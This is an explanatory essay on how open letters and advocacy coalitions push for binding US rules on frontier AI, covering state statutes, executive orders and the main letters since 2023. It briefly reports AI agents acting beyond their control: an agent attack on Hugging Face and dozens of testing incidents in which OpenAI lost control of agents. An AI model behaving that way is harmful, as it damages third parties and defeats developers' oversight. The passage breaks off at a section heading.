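# Public campaigns and open letters as a route to binding AI safety regulation

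## What would make an AI safety rule binding, and how could a letter help bring one about?

An open letter is a public text addressed to governments, companies or the public, and its force comes from the people and organisations that sign it. Scientists, campaign groups, unions, churches and politicians of the left and right have signed such letters about advanced AI since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The early letters were mostly warnings, but many later ones include demands for laws that would require testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), require outside audits, or ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks.

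Open letters have no legal force, so companies and legislators can ignore them. Campaigners still use them to seek laws. Whether this makes sense depends on what a law must contain to bind an AI developer, and on how signatures could persuade legislators to pass it.

### Duty, check and consequence

A rule binds a company if the law places a duty on the company, an authority can check whether the company has met it, and a breach leads to a penalty, a court order or a refusal of permission. A promise that no law compels a company to keep is a voluntary commitment, even if the company formally signs it.

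Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a safety accord on 29 September 2026 after a meeting with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described a four-point plan for internal controls and outside audits, with a board-level committee to review each company's progress. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, so the accord creates no legal duty and no legal consequence for breach. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that in December the six agreed to each form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline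 for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses one of the agreed dates can expect bad press but no fine.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, meets all three tests. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year before the accord, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* it was the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause, which sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that does not publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

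Checking compliance is the weaker part, because the Attorney General first has to learn of a breach. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

The office can compel answers when it chooses to. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in late September 2026 over a July attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta sued in November, alleging in the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public. The power to compel answers matters because investigators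 can learn what a company has not made public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed 27.

The claims Xinhua listed come under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. Voluntary safety promises may therefore have some legal force. A company that falsely describes its safety practices may be misleading the public under ordinary business law, even if no statute required it to adopt those practices.

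### The range of demands, from disclosure to prohibition

A rule can bind and still ask for little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low floor: a company adopts "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. The demands in letters and bills go a good deal further than that. In rising order of strength they are:

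1. Disclosure. The developer publishes how it handles risk. Under SB 53, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, this includes public reports on a model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of risk assessments.
2. Incident reporting. The developer tells the state when something goes badly wrong. In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.
3. Independent audit. A body that the developer does not control checks its safety practices. Illinois will require one every year from 2028 of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, Latham & Watkins report.
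4. Government-set standards. Officials, and not the developer, decide what counts as safe enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the US Senate for this on 16 September 2026.
5. Pre-release approval. A model stays off the market until the government agrees to its release. Humans First, a conservative group, asked Trump in May 2026 for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval", in the words that the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes.
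6. Prohibition. Nobody may build the system at all. The signers of a statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

The biggest step on this scale is probably the one from audits to government-set standards, because the developer then loses control over what the auditor measures. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that Illinois's auditors will confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A company could therefore pass by following a thin plan and fail by falling short of an ambitious one.

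A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. How strictly it binds the company depends on what a court later finds reasonable.

Bills get weaker as they gather opponents. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill's backers dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. Audits then reappeared in Illinois's SB 315, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In Washington, support has fallen most visibly for requiring government approval of models. Even officials who favour testing models have backed away from it, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

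### Who can make such a rule in the United States

Most of the large developers are American, so the campaigns have had to work through American institutions. These institutions split the power to make rules in a way that can confuse foreign readers.

A federal statute is a bill that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that both houses pass again by two-thirds majorities after the president vetoes it. It can place a duty on every developer in the country. It is also slow to pass and hard to repeal.

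An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it generally needs a basis in statute to impose a duty on a private company. When the White House was considering a review system for frontier models in the spring of 2026, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the administration could set up a voluntary system but had no authority to make vetting compulsory. The system in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is voluntary. Liu explains in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) that companies may submit an unreleased model for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system works, and in September advocates were still asking Trump to publish the framework behind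 the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

A new president can also revoke an executive order. President Biden's 2023 order used a Cold War defence production law to require AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

A president does control how the government runs itself and what it buys. Liu's example is the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which began in 2014 as voluntary guidance. Auditors of federal agencies built its categories into their yearly reviews in 2016, and a 2017 order required the agencies to use it, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors followed, and several states gave companies with a matching security programme a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.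 Liu contrasts this with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2012 that the administration meant to turn into law. The government was not Facebook's customer, so it had no business to withhold if the company ignored the principles. Industry attacked the 2015 draft bill as too strict, privacy advocates said it was full of loopholes, and no one in Congress sponsored it.

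That comparison gives only limited hope to people who see a voluntary AI framework as a first step, because the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole. Americans for Responsible Innovation has tried the same approach with AI. The Miami Herald reported its proposal that companies should have to pass a safety review to be eligible for government contracts. A developer that didn't need federal contracts could decline the review. The group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department, which would require a statute.

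Congress has left room for state law, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI statute. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) put the three states at roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. That seems a fair description of the laws' reach, since a developer has little reason to write a separate safety plan for each state.

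But Congress can pass a statute that displaces state rules on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 similarly displaces local AI regulation, so a city such as Chicago cannot add its own. A federal act could displace the Illinois law in turn and replace it with a weaker rule or none at all. Alternatively, Congress could set a federal floor, a national minimum that leaves states free to require more. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 asked for a floor and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

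### Four ways a letter could lead to a law

Legislators can't take up every problem, and a letter might help simply by putting AI safety on their agenda. If so, hearings, questions and bills should increase soon after a letter appears, especially in chambers that had ignored the subject, and members should mention the letter when they explain why they acted. Timing alone would prove little, because letters tend to follow events that would have drawn attention anyway. The September letter to the Senate cites the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", and Duball names such incidents among the pressures behind the White House accord. A hearing that followed a letter sent in a month without such events would be stronger evidence.

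Legislators who already know the issue may not know who agrees about it, and a letter can show them. How much they learn depends on who signs. They learn little when a safety institute asks for safety rules, because they expect it to. But when Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, tells Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval", a Republican senator learns that the demand has backers on the right. If letters work this way, a few unexpected signers should influence legislators more than thousands of predictable ones, and the legislators who change their minds should be those who trust the unexpected signers.

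A letter can also give politicians cover, making it less risky to state an opinion they already hold. A politician may have favoured a rule for years and kept quiet for fear of their own side. In May 2026, according to Axios, the prevailing view inside the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and knocking down most state AI laws. A Republican who disagreed publicly was taking a risk, but a smaller one if they could point to more than 60 Trump allies who had said the same thing. To distinguish the effect of cover from that of information, one would look for private support before the letter, public support after it, and politicians who mention the signers when their own party attacks them. The effect of cover should be largest where party leaders are hostile to the rule, and close to nothing where they already agree with it.

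The slowest way a letter can help bring about a binding rule is by getting its signers to work together. To publish a joint letter, groups have to agree on wording, exchange contacts and find out which demands their partners can accept. They can then lobby together for years, even if nobody in government reads the letter. If a letter works this way, the same names should turn up in later letters, in committee testimony and among the sponsors of bills, with a lag of months or more before any law.

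*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) has the backing of a coalition of groups that usually oppose each other, with Progressive Democrats of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders. At least eight of the 20 organisations on the September letter to the Senate had endorsed the declaration, counting the Economic Security Project and its lobbying arm as one. People from three of the eight (the Future of Life Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Institute for Family Studies) also signed the Humans First letter in May. This overlap is consistent with letters building coalitions, but equally consistent with an existing coalition writing the letters. The only way to tell is to look at what the groups were doing together beforehand.

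### The organisers

A handful of groups organise or sign most of these letters.

- The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for AI regulation for years. Its largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Its position, in the words of Anthony Aguirre that Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, published, is that Big Tech "cannot self-regulate".
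- The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has given it several million dollars. A separate Action Fund does its lobbying.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group that lobbies Congress and the administration for enforceable federal rules.
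- Encode began in 2020 as a student movement and was one of the outside groups that sponsored SB 53.
- Humans First speaks to Trump's own supporters. Its chair is Amy Kremer, whom The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes as a longtime activist in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement.
- The Alliance for Secure AI, whose Brendan Steinhauser signed the Humans First letter, works alongside both conservative and progressive groups.
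- PauseAI, a volunteer movement that started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems.
- ControlAI started in Britain and lobbies legislators one by one for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

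## How did open letters on AI move from a six-month pause to demands shared by left and right?

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was reported in the press. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

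The pause got most of the attention, but the letter also called for measures that could go into a law: new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. It came with no draft bill, and its main demand was unclear because nobody had settled what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, but did not give a figure.

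Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The institute's staff had written the text in consultation with the heads of several non-profits and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Somebody posted the letter on social media before the planned date, and the early list then included some people who had never signed. The institute now counts 31,810 signatories. No major developer paused, and Musk later founded his own AI lab, xAI.

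### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement, 22 words long, whose signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people can struggle to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They hoped that a short statement would open up the discussion.

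More than 350 people signed the statement at launch. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The statement contains no request to anyone in particular, so the three executives could sign it and continue training models.

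### What governments did over the following months

In the week of the pause letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO called on governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July seven companies made a voluntary commitment to the White House to test their models before release.

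The Future of Life Institute and the student group Encode Justice published a letter in favour of licensing on 25 October. Five days later President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at the start of November. Biden's order lasted until Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025.

The order of these events does not show that one caused another. Millions of people had been using ChatGPT since late 2022, and the release of GPT-4 would probably have led to hearings by itself. The European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, and UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that year.

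The institute still quickly claimed some credit. Its staff wrote in the Future of Life Institute FAQs on 31 March that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter" to urge member states to move faster. If so, the letter affected the pace of work already under way. The October letter is also weak evidence of influence, since officials must have finished most of Biden's order before the letter appeared, and the order did not create a licensing system.

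### Why people signed

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, examined whether people who signed a letter calling for a pause wanted one. They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people, and others filled in a short form.

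Almost nobody had expected a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and hoped a public statement would reach someone who could slow it. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", much as a letter might for a politician. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. He said a thousand signatures "won't make a difference" but regulators would. Others mainly wanted the public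 to pay attention. James Koppel, a software researcher who worries most about extinction, said he would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risks more seriously.

Their views on policy were far apart. Koppel thought nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Vardi and two others raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, with varying degrees of certainty. The contributors agreed on little except that AI should not be left entirely to the free market.

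This was a course paper with a small sample, and about three in four of the people the students contacted did not contribute. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the bias. They also did the interviews some weeks after the letter came out, when no lab had paused, so people may have played down a hope that had already failed. Hindsight can hardly explain Vardi's remark, though, and officials who took each signature as a vote for a six-month pause would have badly misread at least some of these people.

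### The complaint about present harms

The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four objected to the letter within days. They argued that it drew attention to imaginary "digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of digital minds made the products look more impressive than they were, which benefits the companies that sell them. They wanted regulators to enforce transparency and protect workers instead.

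The Future of Life Institute replied that people can be concerned about both kinds of harm, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made the same argument about the extinction statement. In the center's release, he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and argued that governments also had to confront the possibility of extinction.

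It matters whether attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. The MIT interviews are some evidence that the two groups were less opposed than they sounded. Several signatories talked about the low pay and poor treatment of content moderators, job losses, and the concentration of wealth in a few companies, concerns that Bender and Gebru could have endorsed. But legislators had the letter, not the interviews, and the 22-word extinction statement doesn't mention moderators or jobs.

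The later appeals came much closer to the critics' positions. By March 2026 Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a longtime critic of the largest technology companies, was endorsing a text that the Future of Life Institute had organised.

### A ban with two conditions

In February 2024, the institute and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other retired public figures, wrote an open letter to world leaders about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. It has drawn 2,672 signatures, far fewer than the institute gathered when it went back to a single demand.

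The Future of Life Institute's 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions are met, how many scientists must agree, or how public support would be measured.

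Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and Hinton. Other early signatories included Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who has advised the Pope on AI. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. In July 2026, company staff published a letter of their own. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed in 2023, are not among the names the institute publicised.

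The signature count passed 15,000 on the first day and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, was close to 65,000 by the end of the month. Of the first 71,390 signatures, 5,000 came from a petition by Ekō, an online campaign group. The institute's website has since shown 134,015, more than four times the total for the pause letter.

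The institute published a poll on the same day, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that claim, because someone can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

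The signatories understood the proposal in different ways. Hardin (2026) collected their comments for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also thought it unnecessary. If Russell is right, the prohibition ends once engineers have made the technology adequately safe, but Moore's objection would still apply even if it were proven safe.

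*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collected the public argument that followed. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought the statement felt nice to sign only because it left out how a ban would work. He argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence anyway, and that coordination would create a global body with enormous power, which he regarded as a danger in itself. He particularly disliked the conditions for ending the ban. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never exist, but he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had thought the conditions were a concession to people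 like Ball.

Tegmark answered that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander, another blogger, made the related point that a statement lets people discover how many others share their view, and they can draw up plans afterwards. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He is surely right, since an inspector can find children in a factory, while no one has an agreed test for whether a training run will produce superintelligence. But Tegmark and Alexander were arguing about the order of events, and people can demand a law before anyone drafts it, even if it is hard to draft. Their argument leaves open who will do the drafting and whether the signers will still agree when they see the result.

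### The New Orleans declaration

The institute's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, grew out of several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans on 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen (2026) described the meeting in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel without knowing who else would be there, and church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives. Tegmark had invited many of them personally. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, had already been to a trial meeting in Manhattan.

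The organisers kept the AI industry out. In 2017 they had included it, and leading technologists attended the conference that produced the institute's 23 Asilomar principles for AI research. Altman and Musk endorsed those principles. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that company interests tend to take over such meetings because of the companies' size and money.

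Even the least popular point won the approval of 94 per cent of those present. That probably reflects real agreement, despite how mixed the group was. It also reflects who was invited and the earlier workshops, where the drafters could have dropped anything likely to cause a fight. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but did not attend the meeting.

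The institute published the result on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five headings. By a rough count about a third of them can take full effect only through law, including these:

- A prohibition on developing superintelligence, with the same two conditions as in the October statement.
- Review of highly autonomous systems before development, by an independent body with authority to forbid them.
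- Testing of chatbots before release, as with drugs, for harms such as an increase in suicidal thoughts.
- Clear labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work.
- Liability for developers and deployers, with time limits on lawsuits that allow for harms that emerge slowly.
- Criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children, or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.
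- A bar on legal personhood for AI systems.

A company could test its chatbots or label their output without waiting for Congress, but it could not make its competitors do the same, create a crime or change a limitation period. Review before development is a stronger demand than pre-release approval because it would let the government refuse permission before the model exists.

Other principles would have governments refuse AI companies bailouts or exemptions from oversight. Some are too vague to write into law. It is hard to imagine a court deciding whether a company had created "authentic value", or whether an AI system was free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests".

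At launch, the institute named about twenty prominent individuals and organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and mentioned over a hundred more. The declaration now has 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. The organisations include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

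The institute first told journalists that the AFL-CIO had signed, and had to correct this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Tech Institute supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the five headings, but it attached a statement with eight further demands, including stronger collective bargaining rights, copyright protection, and a say for workers in AI research and development. In the statement, the Tech Institute also refuses to concede that AI adoption is inevitable.

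### What holds the signatories together

Distrust of large AI companies is the most widely shared feeling. Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that Altman and Musk had "utter contempt for the average person's welfare". *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Michael Toscano, of the Institute for Family Studies, accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Both men want to restrain the same companies, but Minsky was talking about economic injustice and mental health, while Toscano was talking about the nature of human beings.

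Campaigners can promote the declaration in the language of the left or the right. Ekō's petition, *Pro Human Declaration* (2026), seeks a million public signatures and presents the declaration as a defence against billionaires who want "to make the rich even more filthy rich". A member of the Congress of Christian Leaders might well sign the declaration but dislike how the petition presents it.

Protecting children is the easiest subject to agree on, because teachers, parents' groups and churches can all support principles against emotionally manipulating the young without giving anything up. Five days after the declaration appeared, the institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on a form for reporting harm from AI companions, though such a form is far from a binding rule.

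Jobs are harder for the coalition to agree on. Everyone in it dislikes the idea of machines replacing workers, and the declaration includes a principle that the public should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates. But it omits collective bargaining, which unions see as the way to get that share and many conservatives oppose. The Tech Institute covered collective bargaining in its separate statement, which the conservative endorsers did not have to sign.

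The religious signatories mostly worry about human dignity, family and the moral wrong of making a substitute for people. Hinton, Bengio and Russell worry that people will lose control of the machines and perhaps die. A ban on superintelligence suits both groups, but extinction has become less prominent in the statements since 2023. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement was entirely about extinction. The introduction to the 2025 statement lists it last, after economic obsolescence and the loss of liberty, and the declaration itself does not use the word.

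Left and right seem most likely to split over national sovereignty. A ban that only Americans obeyed would not stop anyone else, so most supporters of a ban expect to need an agreement with China. When Tristan Harris, a campaigner on technology and ethics, signed the 2025 statement, he hoped the leaders of both countries were listening. But supporters of an "America First" policy tend to distrust international bodies. Neither the 2025 statement nor the declaration mentions a treaty. Campaigners who wanted one called for it in a separate text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025.

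The declaration's supporters also share opponents, which may help unite them. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported fierce criticism from people in Silicon Valley and the White House, who accused the institute of spreading doom and helping China catch up. In March, half an hour into a Humans First meeting in a New York church, David Sacks, then a leading White House adviser on AI, attacked the group on X. He called it "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

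That meeting brought together Allen from the right and Jeremy Ornstein from the left, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate activist group. Their partnership lasted a month. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, Humans First then announced that it was an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", led by Amy Kremer. The two sides may have been unable to work together, or the organisers may have decided that a Republican White House would listen only to its own people. In either case, left and right found it easier to sign the same letter than to work in the same organisation.

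The Future of Life Institute argues that the agreement extends well beyond the signatories. For its *New Poll* (2026), a polling firm asked 1,004 likely voters in February to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Eighty per cent preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI, though few people would choose the second option as worded. Sixty-nine per cent wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe, which is a more informative result because a ban is a definite policy. The institute has also put up to $8 million into advertising in five states, though as a charity it cannot endorse candidates.

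### Does a broader coalition mean a vaguer demand?

The usual expectation is that a wider range of signatories can agree on less. The four texts allow a rough test.

| Text | Length | Demand | Who must act | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 590 words | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI labs, or governments if the labs do not | A government moratorium as a fallback |
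| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Nobody named | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | No development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named, though only governments can prohibit | A prohibition, with no authority or penalty named |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | About 880 words | 33 principles, from a ban on superintelligence to labels on AI content | Developers, deployers and, mostly by implication, lawmakers | Independent oversight, civil liability, criminal penalties for executives |

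The pause letter fits the expectation, since its best-known backers were technologists and academics and it is the only one of the four with a fixed period and a clear addressee. The other three fit less well. The extinction statement has the least content, yet its signatories were mostly scientists and executives, without the unions, churches and partisan broadcasters who came later. The declaration has both the widest coalition and the most specific penalties.

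The extinction statement stood out because its signatories included the people any rule would bind. This suggests that demands lose more content when company heads have to agree to them than when left and right do. If so, Javorsky was right to keep companies out of New Orleans.

The declaration's wide support had a different drawback. Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* "agree with the spirit" of its principles, which leaves them a lot of room to disagree on specifics. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of consumer AI at Microsoft, signed it. Three months before the declaration came out, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reported that he was determined to build a superintelligence "aligned with human interests" and promised to halt the work if it threatened people. He may see no conflict between that and a principle that prohibits development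 until there is a scientific consensus on safety. Legislators cannot tell from his signature which of the 33 principles he would defend at a hearing.

The later coalitions were broader and also more ambitious, since an open-ended ban is a much bigger demand than a six-month pause. But their texts were less exact about who decides and when. A legislator could have turned the pause letter into a bill of a page or two by adding a threshold. To do the same with the Statement on Superintelligence, a legislator would have to invent the test, the authority and the penalty, and the left and right of the coalition might disagree about all three.

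Specific demands also carry a risk. thezvi declined to sign the pause letter but was at first glad that it existed. By 2025 he thought he had been wrong to be glad, because opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted that particular pause. A ban with no date may appeal to the people who organise letters partly because it can't visibly fail the way a demand with a date can.

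Four texts are too few to show whether the range of signatories explains the differences between them. The Future of Life Institute also organised three of the four, so the differences may owe as much to what its staff had learned by 2026 as to who signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* treated the vagueness of the 2025 statement as one stage in a process, saying that the Center's own one-sentence statement of 2023 was meant to establish that experts saw a risk and that the 2025 statement added a call to act on it.

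Groups that wanted to write something a committee could use addressed their letters to a single recipient and worked with fewer partners. Examples are the Humans First letter to Trump and the September letter to the Senate.

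## Why do the letters compare AI with aircraft, drugs and reactors, and does the comparison hold?

The Humans First letter, as quoted in the Washington Examiner, compared AI with reactors and aircraft: "Nuclear materials are strictly controlled. Aviation systems undergo rigorous certification." *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* called for companies to test chatbots before release, as drug companies test drugs. Some officials in Washington spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, but the executive order of June 2026 ruled out any such system, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

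Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody should use a technology that can kill many people until its maker has shown that it is safe.
2. Frontier AI can do harm on that scale, or soon will.
3. So developers should have to show that a frontier model is safe before anyone uses it.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but both need some work.

American law does not require prior approval for every deadly technology. Car crashes kill more than 35,000 Americans a year, yet no federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the government tests some cars afterwards and can order recalls. Congress has tended to require prior approval where one failure can kill many people at once, or where buyers cannot judge the danger themselves. Frontier AI plausibly fits both descriptions.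 It also has few makers, which makes approval more practical. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying aviation's approval system to AI, gives this as one reason the system could work.

The claim about harm combines a statement about the present with a forecast. According to the Humans First letter, the most powerful systems "can now, or soon will be able to" help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. For now, the claim rests mainly on the forecast. Anthropic judged that the models it had in mid-July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Because a regulator takes years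 to set up, the prospect of such harm may justify starting now, even if it is a poor reason to keep today's models off the market.

### How aircraft, drugs and reactors get approval

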